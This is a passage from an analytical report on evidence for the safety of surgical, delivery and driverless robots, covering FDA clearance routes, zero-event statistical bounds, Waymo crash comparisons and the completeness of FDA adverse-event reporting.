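| Adverse events | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (5.1%) |

The matching malfunction rates are weak evidence that the robot was equally reliable at both hospitals. Feldkirch had only 59 operations, so one more malfunction there would have raised its rate to 5.1%. The study's abstract gives a higher overall figure, 12 malfunctions or 4.1%, apparently because two operations had more than one kind of fault and it counts each of them twice.

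A trial at one hospital can miss problems that appear at another. A trial at Feldkirch alone would have shown that the robot's arms never collided and almost never ran out of room to move, while one at Klaipeda would have shown trouble moving in nearly a third of operations. The combined figure of 25.4% does not match the rate at either hospital.

Abendstein and colleagues attribute collisions mainly to lack of space, especially when the surgeon uses four arms. Feldkirch has an operating room used only for gynaecology, whereas Klaipeda's also serves other departments, so its layout may suit the robot less well. Staff could usually resolve collisions by adjusting the arms manually.

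This explanation is plausible for the collisions but less convincing for limited motion. Abendstein and colleagues link limited motion to difficult anatomy and say that experienced surgeons can work around it. Klaipeda's patients don't seem to have been harder cases, since only 4.7% had had relevant abdominal surgery, compared with 42.4% at Feldkirch, and the average body mass index was similar. But Klaipeda started in August 2019, more than two years before Feldkirch, so its figures may include more of the surgeons' early experience with the robot. Or the two teams may have kept records differently. The robot warns when an arm may run out of movement, and one team could have recorded every warning while the other recorded only those that caused trouble.

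So the results from the second hospital showed a large difference but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers would need a shared definition of limited motion, results by date, and preferably a third hospital. Even so, a manufacturer that saw only the Feldkirch results would have had no reason to examine operating room layout.

Six patients had adverse events, and an assessment found that the robot had probably contributed to one, a severe bladder injury. Nobody died in connection with the operation or the robot. Abendstein and colleagues conclude that the Senhance is a viable option for hysterectomy, and their short-term safety results point that way. But the study had no comparison group and included only patients suitable for keyhole surgery. Its data come from a registry named after the robot's manufacturer, TransEnterix.

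It also counted complications for only 30 days, although it was open to patients with cancer as well as those with benign disease. An operation for cancer can go smoothly and still leave cancer cells behind, which may not become apparent for years. In August 2021, FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for removing breasts or for preventing or treating breast cancer. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes FDA as saying that it had not evaluated survival or recurrence for any such robot. FDA had also heard allegations that surgeons were running mastectomy studies without the oversight it requires for research with significant risks.

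### Why a robot can skip the trial

In the United States, a robot can go on sale without most of the stages that IDEAL recommends. The usual route is 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows FDA that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and no difference in technology may raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe. FDA cleared the Senhance this way, with the da Vinci Si as a comparison device for gynaecological and colorectal operations.

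The reasoning behind 510(k) is that a trial of a device much like an old one would cost a lot, delay improvements, and mostly confirm what doctors already know. This makes sense for small mechanical changes. In November 2023, for example, FDA cleared a new feature for a da Vinci robot that lets the surgeon adjust the depth of the point around which an instrument arm pivots. Engineers can measure a pivot point on a bench, and Innolitics' *K231798* (2023), an entry in a database of FDA decisions, lists software tests, a usability evaluation, and durability tests, but no clinical data.

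The argument is weaker for learned software. Two programs can serve the same purpose and make equally few mistakes on average, yet fail on different patients. One might misread scans of people with metal implants, and the other might misread scans of children. Showing that a new program is equivalent to an older one therefore reveals little about which patients are at risk. SAGES, an American society of surgeons, says in a white paper on AI that regulators often rely on technical benchmarks that may not translate into better results or greater safety for patients. For example, a program may outline an organ accurately on recorded video without helping the surgeon avoid injuring it.

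This is largely why many AI-enabled devices reach patients without a clinical trial. The route allows a trial but doesn't usually require one, and a manufacturer that can show equivalence more cheaply has little reason to pay for one.

A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* suggests that problems often emerge soon after authorisation. It linked 182 recalls to 60 AI-enabled medical devices, and 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation. A recall is a formal correction or removal of a product in use, and it may be no more than a software update. Early recalls could mean that the first year of sales exposes faults that a trial would have found, had there been one, but they could also mean that manufacturers watch new products closely. In addition, a device that has been on the market for only a year cannot have had a late recall. The study covered AI-enabled medical devices of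 all kinds, so its figures are not a recall rate for robots.

FDA can ask for more. The MIRA Surgical System, a small surgical robot, went through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no suitable predecessor. According to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, FDA required the manufacturer to test whether people can use the robot safely in every setting it is meant for. The labelling must summarise the clinical testing, including who took part and which adverse events occurred. It must also state that FDA has not evaluated the robot for cancer outcomes, so surgeons can at least see what the evidence covers.

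Regulators can also widen a robot's authorisation in steps. Medtronic (2026) announced in November that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot for general surgery, after an earlier clearance for urology. The new clearance covers gallbladder removal, gastric bypass, hernia repair and appendix removal, among other operations. Americans have about 3.5 million of these operations a year, by Medtronic's count. This process differs from a staged trial, even though the robot moves from one field to the next, because a clearance specifies which operations a robot may be used for without limiting how many hospitals may begin at once. It also has nothing like the stopping rule in the table above.

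According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, FDA asked in an August discussion paper whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before it goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a case for this because some failures appear only in use, but it would also expose more patients to them.

### The rules FDA is writing for surgical robots

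In September 2026 FDA published a draft of what seems to be its first formal guidance on surgical robots. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists it as *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices - Premarket Submissions*. The 50-page draft sets out what FDA wants to see before it authorises a robot. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that it covers, among other things, the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of the instrument's position, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data and training.

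A manufacturer can test most of these before the first patient. That should help with failures like Klaipeda's console and camera malfunctions. It will probably help less with failures that depend on the building or the staff, unless the clinical data come from more than one kind of hospital.

Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, a blog post from an insurer, explains that FDA's draft recommendations apply to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, with the console in the same operating room as the patient. The draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from somewhere else, although FDA says that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. The console's location matters for safety because a surgeon in the same room can walk over to the patient if the connection fails, while one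 in another city depends on whoever is at the bedside.

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its guidance and to address questions about animal testing and simulation. AdvaMed, a trade association for device manufacturers, asked in November for more risk-based, less prescriptive guidance, according to Targeted News Service. The manufacturers' objection is reasonable if a detailed rule forces them to run tests that don't suit their robot, but they also have an interest in running fewer tests. The weaknesses in the TUG delivery robots were found only because one hospital paid for an audit, which is a reason to keep requiring security tests before sale.

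Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is one of FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The recommendations in such guidance aren't legally binding, but manufacturers who ignore them risk a slower review.

FDA is still collecting views on autonomous and remotely operated robots. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026, open to manufacturers, doctors, patients and anyone else interested. According to Medmarc, the agenda included basic matters such as terminology, as well as technical questions, benefits and risks, and future policy for robots that are not yet on sale.

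Medmarc notes that in August the US government research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including ones that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. A trial of such a robot could use shadow mode to check whether the software recognises a clot on a scan, but learning how hard the robot pushes against the wall of an artery would have to wait for supervised use. The supervising doctor may then have very little time to step in before the artery tears.

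## How much uneventful use does it take to show that a robot is safe?

In the staged trial described earlier, the delivery robots could operate without attendants after 500 supervised trips in which nobody had to prevent harm. That record does not rule out a robot that would cause harm once in 200 trips on average, since such a robot has about an 8% chance of completing 500 trips without incident.

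### The rule of three

Suppose every use of a robot carries the same unknown probability *p* of an injury, and no use affects the next. The chance that one use passes without injury is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* uses in a row do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

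(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three says that after *n* independent uses with no event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*. For 500 trips, the bound is about 1 in 167. This is the highest rate that the record fails to rule out, and the actual rate may be far lower. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

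Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in more than 30 cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack to beds without heart monitors. If none of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

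The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed an injury. It also assumes that the uses are independent and resemble future ones. For example, 500 trips down the same empty corridor provide less evidence about safety in crowded corridors than 500 trips down various crowded ones would.

### Seventy-two patients in Shanghai and Wuhan

*Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2018 trial of a robot at three hospitals, with patients who had swallowed radioactive iodine-131, usually to treat thyroid cancer. The robot measured the patients' temperature, blood pressure and radiation to reduce nurses' exposure. The robot and staff using ordinary instruments each measured all 72 patients, and only the order of measurement was randomised.

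Li and colleagues found no adverse event related to the robot and concluded that it had "good safety". By the rule of three, 72 patients without an event put the upper bound on the rate of such events at about 3/72, or 1 in 24. A harm that affects one patient in ten would almost certainly have shown up in the trial, but one that affects one in 30 could still have gone unseen.

Counting the robot's 224 measurement attempts, including repeats, instead of patients would make the result look stronger by lowering the bound to about 1 in 75. But several measurements of one patient in one session aren't independent, because someone with fragile skin, for example, is at higher risk from every contact with the robot.

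The bound also depends on what the researchers counted. Their list of adverse events included collisions with patients, the robot driving off during a measurement, injuries from a blood pressure cuff that was too tight, and skin irritation. It did not include a fright like the one in Macau. Twelve patients had 13 adverse events, and Li and colleagues judged all of them unrelated to the robot but did not explain how they decided. If the robot had caused one of them, the upper bound would rise to about 1 in 16.

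The trial excluded people over 65 and those with heart disease, cognitive impairment, or poor sight or hearing, so the bound does not apply to them. Many hospital patients are in these groups, and a robot may be more likely to harm them.

### A thousand trips a day

Suppose the hypothetical hospital wants to show that its delivery robots injure someone on fewer than one trip in 100,000. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1/100,000 gives 300,000 injury-free trips, which take 300 days at 1,000 trips a day. This target isn't especially strict, since a fleet that only just met it would injure three or four people a year over 365,000 trips.

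A fleet that meets the target can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one injury in 200,000 trips, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trips without an injury. Even a fleet with a true rate of one injury in a million trips would have a 26% chance of failing at the first attempt. After one injury, the hospital would need about 474,000 trips in total to make the same claim.

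Software updates make the problem much worse. If the manufacturer changes the software weekly, each version runs for only 7,000 trips. A week without injuries bounds the injury rate at 3/7,000, or about 1 in 2,300, which is 43 times the target rate. The hospital could freeze the software for 300 days, but its robots would keep mistaking draped beds for people during that time.

### When old evidence still counts

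Restarting the count of uneventful use after every update is too strict, since many updates don't affect safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) warns that reusing old evidence blindly can produce overconfident claims, while rejecting all of it wastes information and requires more costly testing. The same problem arises when the surroundings change but the software doesn't. For example, a driverless car's record from autumn and winter may not represent the hazards of spring and summer.

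How much an old version's safety record counts toward a new version depends on how sure engineers are that the new one is at least as safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes from version A to version B. If engineers are certain that B is safer, every mile that A drove without a death counts for B too. If they are 99% sure, a long enough record for A can establish the safety claim for B without any new miles.

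This reasoning applies roughly to the delivery robots if we treat confidence as a probability. Suppose 300,000 clean trips leave a 5% doubt that the old software met the target, and the engineers have a 10% doubt that the new software is as safe. The combined doubt is at most 15%, so the hospital can claim only 85% confidence in the new software. If the update only rewords a touchscreen message, the engineers' doubt might be 1%. The hospital could then claim 95% confidence in the new software if doubt about the old software were 4%, which would take about 322,000 clean trips.

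The engineers' own figure of 99% is the weak point. Retraining the software to recognise draped beds as objects might also make it treat a patient under a blanket as an object, so that the robot steers round the patient instead of waiting. Nobody should be 99% sure about such a change without evidence from targeted tests or from how often similar past updates caused problems.

Phil Koopman, a veteran self-driving car safety researcher, points out that the assumption that nothing relevant changes is usually wrong. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, agrees but still finds the assumption useful as a best case. For example, a manufacturer with 50,000 failure-free trips can't show a failure rate below one in 100,000 even if every trip counts as evidence, so there is no need to argue about which trips count.

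A hospital can also make the more modest claim that its robots will operate safely for a limited period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for predicting this, called confidence bootstrapping, which ties the prediction to a staged deployment. The fleet starts small, which limits the possible harm, and its growing record then supports predictions over longer periods. For example, 300,000 injury-free trips with unchanged software would put the risk of any injury in the next 1,000 trips at no more than about 1%.

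### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same arithmetic to cars. US traffic crashes then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The paper concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

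Google's self-driving project had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo reached that total mainly by carrying the public, so the evidence came from the public use that a test before release was meant to justify.

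Those miles don't settle the question of deaths. The figure of 275 million applies only if nobody dies and the system stays the same throughout. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes, and it reports them together with serious injuries. Its results for more common crashes are much clearer:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
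| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the benchmark for injury crashes because about 32% of them are never reported to police. Waymo does these calculations itself but publishes the data behind them. Peer reviewers have examined the method, for instance in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

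*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, an article in The Argument defending the figures, conceded that outside analysis would be more credible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since published a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

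That 81% is close to Waymo's 82%, but the underlying figures are very different. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They used a wider urban area, didn't give extra weight to busy districts, and didn't adjust for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer Waymo crashes as injury crashes. For that city, Waymo calculates a 90% reduction, and they calculate about 76%. Both results support the claim that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the difference depends a good deal on the benchmark.

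Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is then 6 per 100 million miles. The human rate in their data was about 2.2, so the record was compatible with a rate nearly three times that of human drivers. Serious injuries and deaths together are so rare in Waymo's larger data set that such a high rate is much less plausible, but that data set doesn't measure deaths separately.

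Other factors complicate the comparison. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people could have been hurt. Nearly half of the crashes took place on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this. The outside researchers also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

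When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it was too early for the company to claim it was saving lives. He estimated that, at that pace, Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo's growth has shortened that time, but it still takes a great many miles to compare death rates.

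He also objects to using the average driver as the standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, he would prefer a comparison with a "careful and competent" driver. That standard is fairer for judging whether a car drives well, but the average is more useful for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. In other research, Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

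Waymo's totals also combine many software releases. The company argues that splitting them up would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that a separate process checks each release. These are reasonable arguments, but the record over 271.3 million miles is still an average across past releases rather than a measure of the one on the road today.

### Near misses as a short cut

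Near misses accumulate much faster than injuries. Suppose the hospital's robots have 100 near misses for every injury. A week of 7,000 trips with no near misses would put an upper limit of about 1 in 2,300 trips on the near-miss rate. Dividing by 100 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 230,000 trips on the injury rate. One week would apparently support a stronger claim than 300 days of watching for injuries.

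This bound holds only if the ratio of near misses to injuries stays the same after an update. New software might keep the robots further from walking staff, which would remove many harmless close passes, but still fail to recognise a patient on the floor. If the ratio fell to ten near misses per injury, the same clean week would support a bound of only 1 in 23,000. A week would also look clean if staff stopped reporting near misses.

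Waymo's figures show how far such a ratio can shift, although they compare minor harm with serious harm, not near misses with injuries. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes and three serious ones, a ratio of about 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, so it was clearly a poor guide, although three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's own ratio precisely.

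A change in the kinds of crash probably explains part of the shift. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. As a result, rear-end collisions make up about half of their injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. Using the human ratio would have made Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they were, but it could make a different machine look safer than it is.

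Near misses are more useful as a warning than as proof of safety. If a hospital's robots start to brake hard near people twice as often after an update, the hospital has good reason to stop them and investigate before anyone is hurt. If they brake hard half as often, they may be failing to detect people, so the hospital should check that before concluding that they are safer. Recording these events automatically, by type and software version, would at least prevent changes in staff reporting from affecting the counts.

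### Why hospital robots lack comparable data

Even for self-driving cars, figures for how far they have driven are often missing. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that American companies must report crashes of self-driving vehicles but not the miles they drive. The researchers found 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, that were serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate Cruise's crash rate without mileage figures. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but that legislation has stalled in Congress.

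Data on hospital robots have the same gap, as in the Tartu trial, and the incident databases don't fill it. The number of injuries is missing for the delivery robot Moxi. If nobody was hurt in its 150,000 trips, the upper bound on its injury rate would be 1 in 50,000 trips.

Individual trials are too small to make up for this. On the German ward where Ohneberg and colleagues planned their pilot, patients stay for about four to seven days. Even if all 16 beds were full for the whole six months and every patient took part, the robot would serve about 420 to 730 people. If none of them were injured, the upper bound on the risk of injury per patient would be between 1 in 140 and 1 in 240.

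Combining records from many hospitals would help, but mobile robots have no natural unit of use like the mile for cars. One trip might cover 20 metres of quiet corridor, while another might cross a crowded lobby. For surgical robots, the unit is the operation, and registries record how many are done, but the numbers can still be small. The Senhance study of 295 hysterectomies recorded no deaths connected with the operation or the robot, which puts an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on that risk.

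Delivery robots also lack a human benchmark. Police forces record car crashes and governments estimate traffic, but a hospital is unlikely to know how many trips its porters make or how often their trolleys hit people. Without those figures, even a precise injury rate for robots wouldn't show whether they had made the corridors safer.

Much of this would be easy to fix. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and to separate supervised from driverless use. A hospital could report its robots' trips the same way and add the software version, since the fleet software already assigns each trip to a robot. Getting the porters' figures would take more work, because someone would have to count their trips and collisions for several months before the robots arrived.

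## Who must report a robot incident, and how complete are the reports?

Calculating an injury rate requires a reliable count of injuries as well as a count of trips. In the United States, who must report injuries depends on the kind of machine. Hospitals and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries involving surgical robots, and companies that run driverless cars must report crashes. If a delivery robot knocks over a visitor in a hospital lobby, the law may not require anyone to report it.

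### From the operating room to FDA

Suppose a surgical robot's arm moves without a command and tears a blood vessel. The surgeon has to open the patient up to stop the bleeding, and the patient recovers. This counts as a serious injury because it took surgery to prevent permanent damage. The rules for reporting it are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The hospital has ten working days to tell the manufacturer, starting when its medical staff learn that the robot may have caused or contributed to the injury. It doesn't have to tell FDA unless the patient dies or the hospital doesn't know who made the robot. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to FDA. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the limit is generally five days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable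 risk of substantial harm to public health. Part 803 counts these as working days.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | To FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days | To the manufacturer, within 10 working days | No duty |
| Importer | To FDA and the manufacturer, within 30 days | To FDA and the manufacturer, within 30 days | To the manufacturer, within 30 days |
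| Manufacturer | To FDA, within 30 days | To FDA, within 30 days | To FDA, within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |

A near miss can go unreported. If the arm had moved but touched nothing, the hospital would have had no duty to tell anyone. The manufacturer would have had to report the malfunction, but only if it had learned of it.

Reporting also depends on judgement, because a report is required when information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, including through user error. A surgeon who attributes bleeding to the patient's anatomy may see no reason to report it. Filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault, and a company can file one while denying it.

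### MAUDE and its replacement

FDA publishes the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, which also includes voluntary reports from doctors, nurses and patients. A typical entry names the device and the type of event and describes what happened, sometimes with the manufacturer's findings after examining the device. FDA removes trade secrets and details that would identify a patient.

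Anyone can search MAUDE, but it covers only the last ten years. A single search returns at most 500 records (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026, *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*). According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the reports alone can't show how common an event is or what caused it. Some events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and FDA doesn't know how often people use each device.

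In March 2026 FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for all the products it regulates. It is meant to replace seven older databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*). Reports on drugs and vaccines moved first, and FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May.

The move of device reports from MAUDE to AEMS may be unfinished, since FDA does not seem to have announced its completion. In July, FDA still said on its website that it "is implementing" AEMS. UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*, which relays an October article from News-Medical, also describes the transition as under way. FDA updated openFDA, its separate public feed of device reports, in September, but it could do that with or without MAUDE, so the update doesn't show whether the move is complete.

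Manufacturers' duties stay the same, according to *Adverse Events Centralized*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The main difference is that AEMS should give access to device reports in near real time and go back to 1986. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that publishing raw reports so quickly could lead people to wrong conclusions. But MAUDE also contains unverified reports, so that danger isn't new. Pitts also complained that FDA's systems collect data without leading to action. A faster database won't change that by itself, and it won't reveal events that nobody reports.

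### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to search more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for surgical robots and their makers. The software removed duplicates, then picked out details from the written descriptions, such as the type of operation and how the surgical team responded. The researchers checked the results by hand.

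They found 10,624 reports: 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries, 8,061 of malfunctions, and 1,028 of events with another label or none. Manufacturers and distributors sent about 98% of them. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period, so there was roughly one report for every 164 operations.

Broken instruments were a common problem, but system errors and video faults were much more likely to make surgeons give up on the robot. (A report can appear in more than one row.)

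| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Switched to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moved or switched on unintentionally, or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

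The number of reports is a poor guide to safety. The FDA received 5,120 reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in robotic surgery in 2013, almost half the total for the 14 years studied. Yet the rate of reported injuries and deaths had stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations since 2007. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that reports of broken instruments jumped because the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, mainly for broken cables, and because the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013.

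Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because some events go unreported and because they used high estimates of the number of operations. The rates are reasonable lower bounds for adverse events, but not for the harm that robots caused. Reporters attributed half of the 86 deaths reported by 2012 to the inherent risks and complications of surgery, and 27 reports gave no cause. The labels were also unreliable, since another 160 reports described injuries but were labeled "malfunction" or "other".

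A decade later, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still call this the most comprehensive set of adverse event data in the field, although surgeons worldwide now perform more than six million robotic operations a year. One of their tables misstates the finding that 13.1% of reports described an injury as a rate of 13.1 per 10,000 reports, which is a hundred times too low. Both figures are proportions of reports rather than operations, so neither measures a patient's risk of injury.

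*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) is more recent but narrower, covering 521 MAUDE reports from 2017 to 2021 on robot-assisted hip replacements. The reports described 546 separate events. More than half were hardware failures, most often a broken handle or platform used to hammer in the new socket. Software failures made up a tenth of all events but accounted for 32 of the 75 that led surgeons to finish by hand.

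Seventy-seven of the reports described an injury. In at least 20 cases, someone noticed only after the operation that the socket was at the wrong angle, so a report filed on the day would have missed the problem. Graefe and colleagues did not calculate how often such events happen.

Totals also depend on how researchers select reports. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used 4,568 da Vinci reports from 2013 to 2023 to train software that recognises harm to patients. Alemzadeh and colleagues had found more reports than that on surgical robots for 2013 alone. The smaller number reflects how Li and colleagues assembled their data, so it isn't evidence that the robot became safer.

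### Late, undated and bundled reports

*Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a *BMJ* study of 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. They sent 71% within 30 days and 13.6% late. About two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, including some that implied the manufacturer had reported an event before learning of it. The "nearly one-third" in the title includes these reports, although they may have been on time.

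Three companies, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Medtronic also makes the Hugo surgical robot, but the study covered devices of every kind, so it doesn't show that reports on surgical robots are equally late. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Most surgical robots are in the risk class between these two.

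Late reports often arrived in large batches. For one glucose monitor, all the late reports arrived in the month the manufacturer recalled it, too late to be much use as a warning. The researchers say that manufacturers may have withheld information or needed time to verify it. Verification is a plausible reason for a delay of a few weeks, but less so for one of six months.

For years, FDA let certain manufacturers report events together in summaries, which went to a database the public could not see. These summaries covered more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. FDA ended that programme in 2019, but *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that the agency continued to accept summary reports under exemptions it never made public.

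HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a second *BMJ* study, which examined those later summaries. Manufacturers sent 6,308 of them between July 2019 and June 2025, covering 159,503 events. They sent 55% after the 30-day deadline, and in 57% they identified no problem with the device or its use. In 423 summaries, the manufacturer gave the number of events as one, so totals based on those numbers miss 11,902 events. High-risk devices accounted for 91% of the events, so the study probably contains little about surgical robots.

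Reports on AI-enabled devices leave out even more than other device reports. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices that FDA had cleared:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |

Most of the 943 reports were not about robots, because 594 of them involved a machine for identifying microbes or a home glucose monitor. But missing locations would matter a great deal for a robot. If its camera software worked well in most hospitals but badly in one with dim corridors, FDA couldn't tell that the reports all came from that hospital.

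Babic and colleagues also argue that the category "malfunction" fits a broken part better than it fits software that performs poorly on a new group of patients. Staff may not recognise this as a malfunction, since the device appears to be working. Even a detailed report may not establish the cause, as Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) notes about the TruDi surgical navigation system.

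### Events that nobody reports

Alemzadeh and colleagues compared MAUDE with studies in which hospitals had counted the faults in their own robotic operations. The hospitals' malfunction rates ranged from 0.4% to 8% and averaged 3%, while the rate in MAUDE was 0.46%, about a sixth of that average. The Senhance robot's malfunction rate in Klaipeda and Feldkirch was 3.4%, close to the hospitals' average.

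Under-reporting may not explain all of the difference, because the hospitals may have counted faults that staff fixed within a minute and that nobody had a duty to report. The gap looks wider for harm to patients. MAUDE has reports of injuries and deaths in 0.08% of operations, while earlier studies found complications in at least 2%. But surgery has complications with or without a robot, so most of that gap could be events that no device rule covers. The gap is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers or hospitals are failing to report harm from robots.

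*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies of how health workers monitor the safety of medical devices. About 45% of workers said they had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys, and the results varied widely. The share of events that workers report could be even lower than these figures suggest, because someone who saw ten events and reported one counts as having reported. It could also be higher, because a colleague may have reported an event that several people saw.

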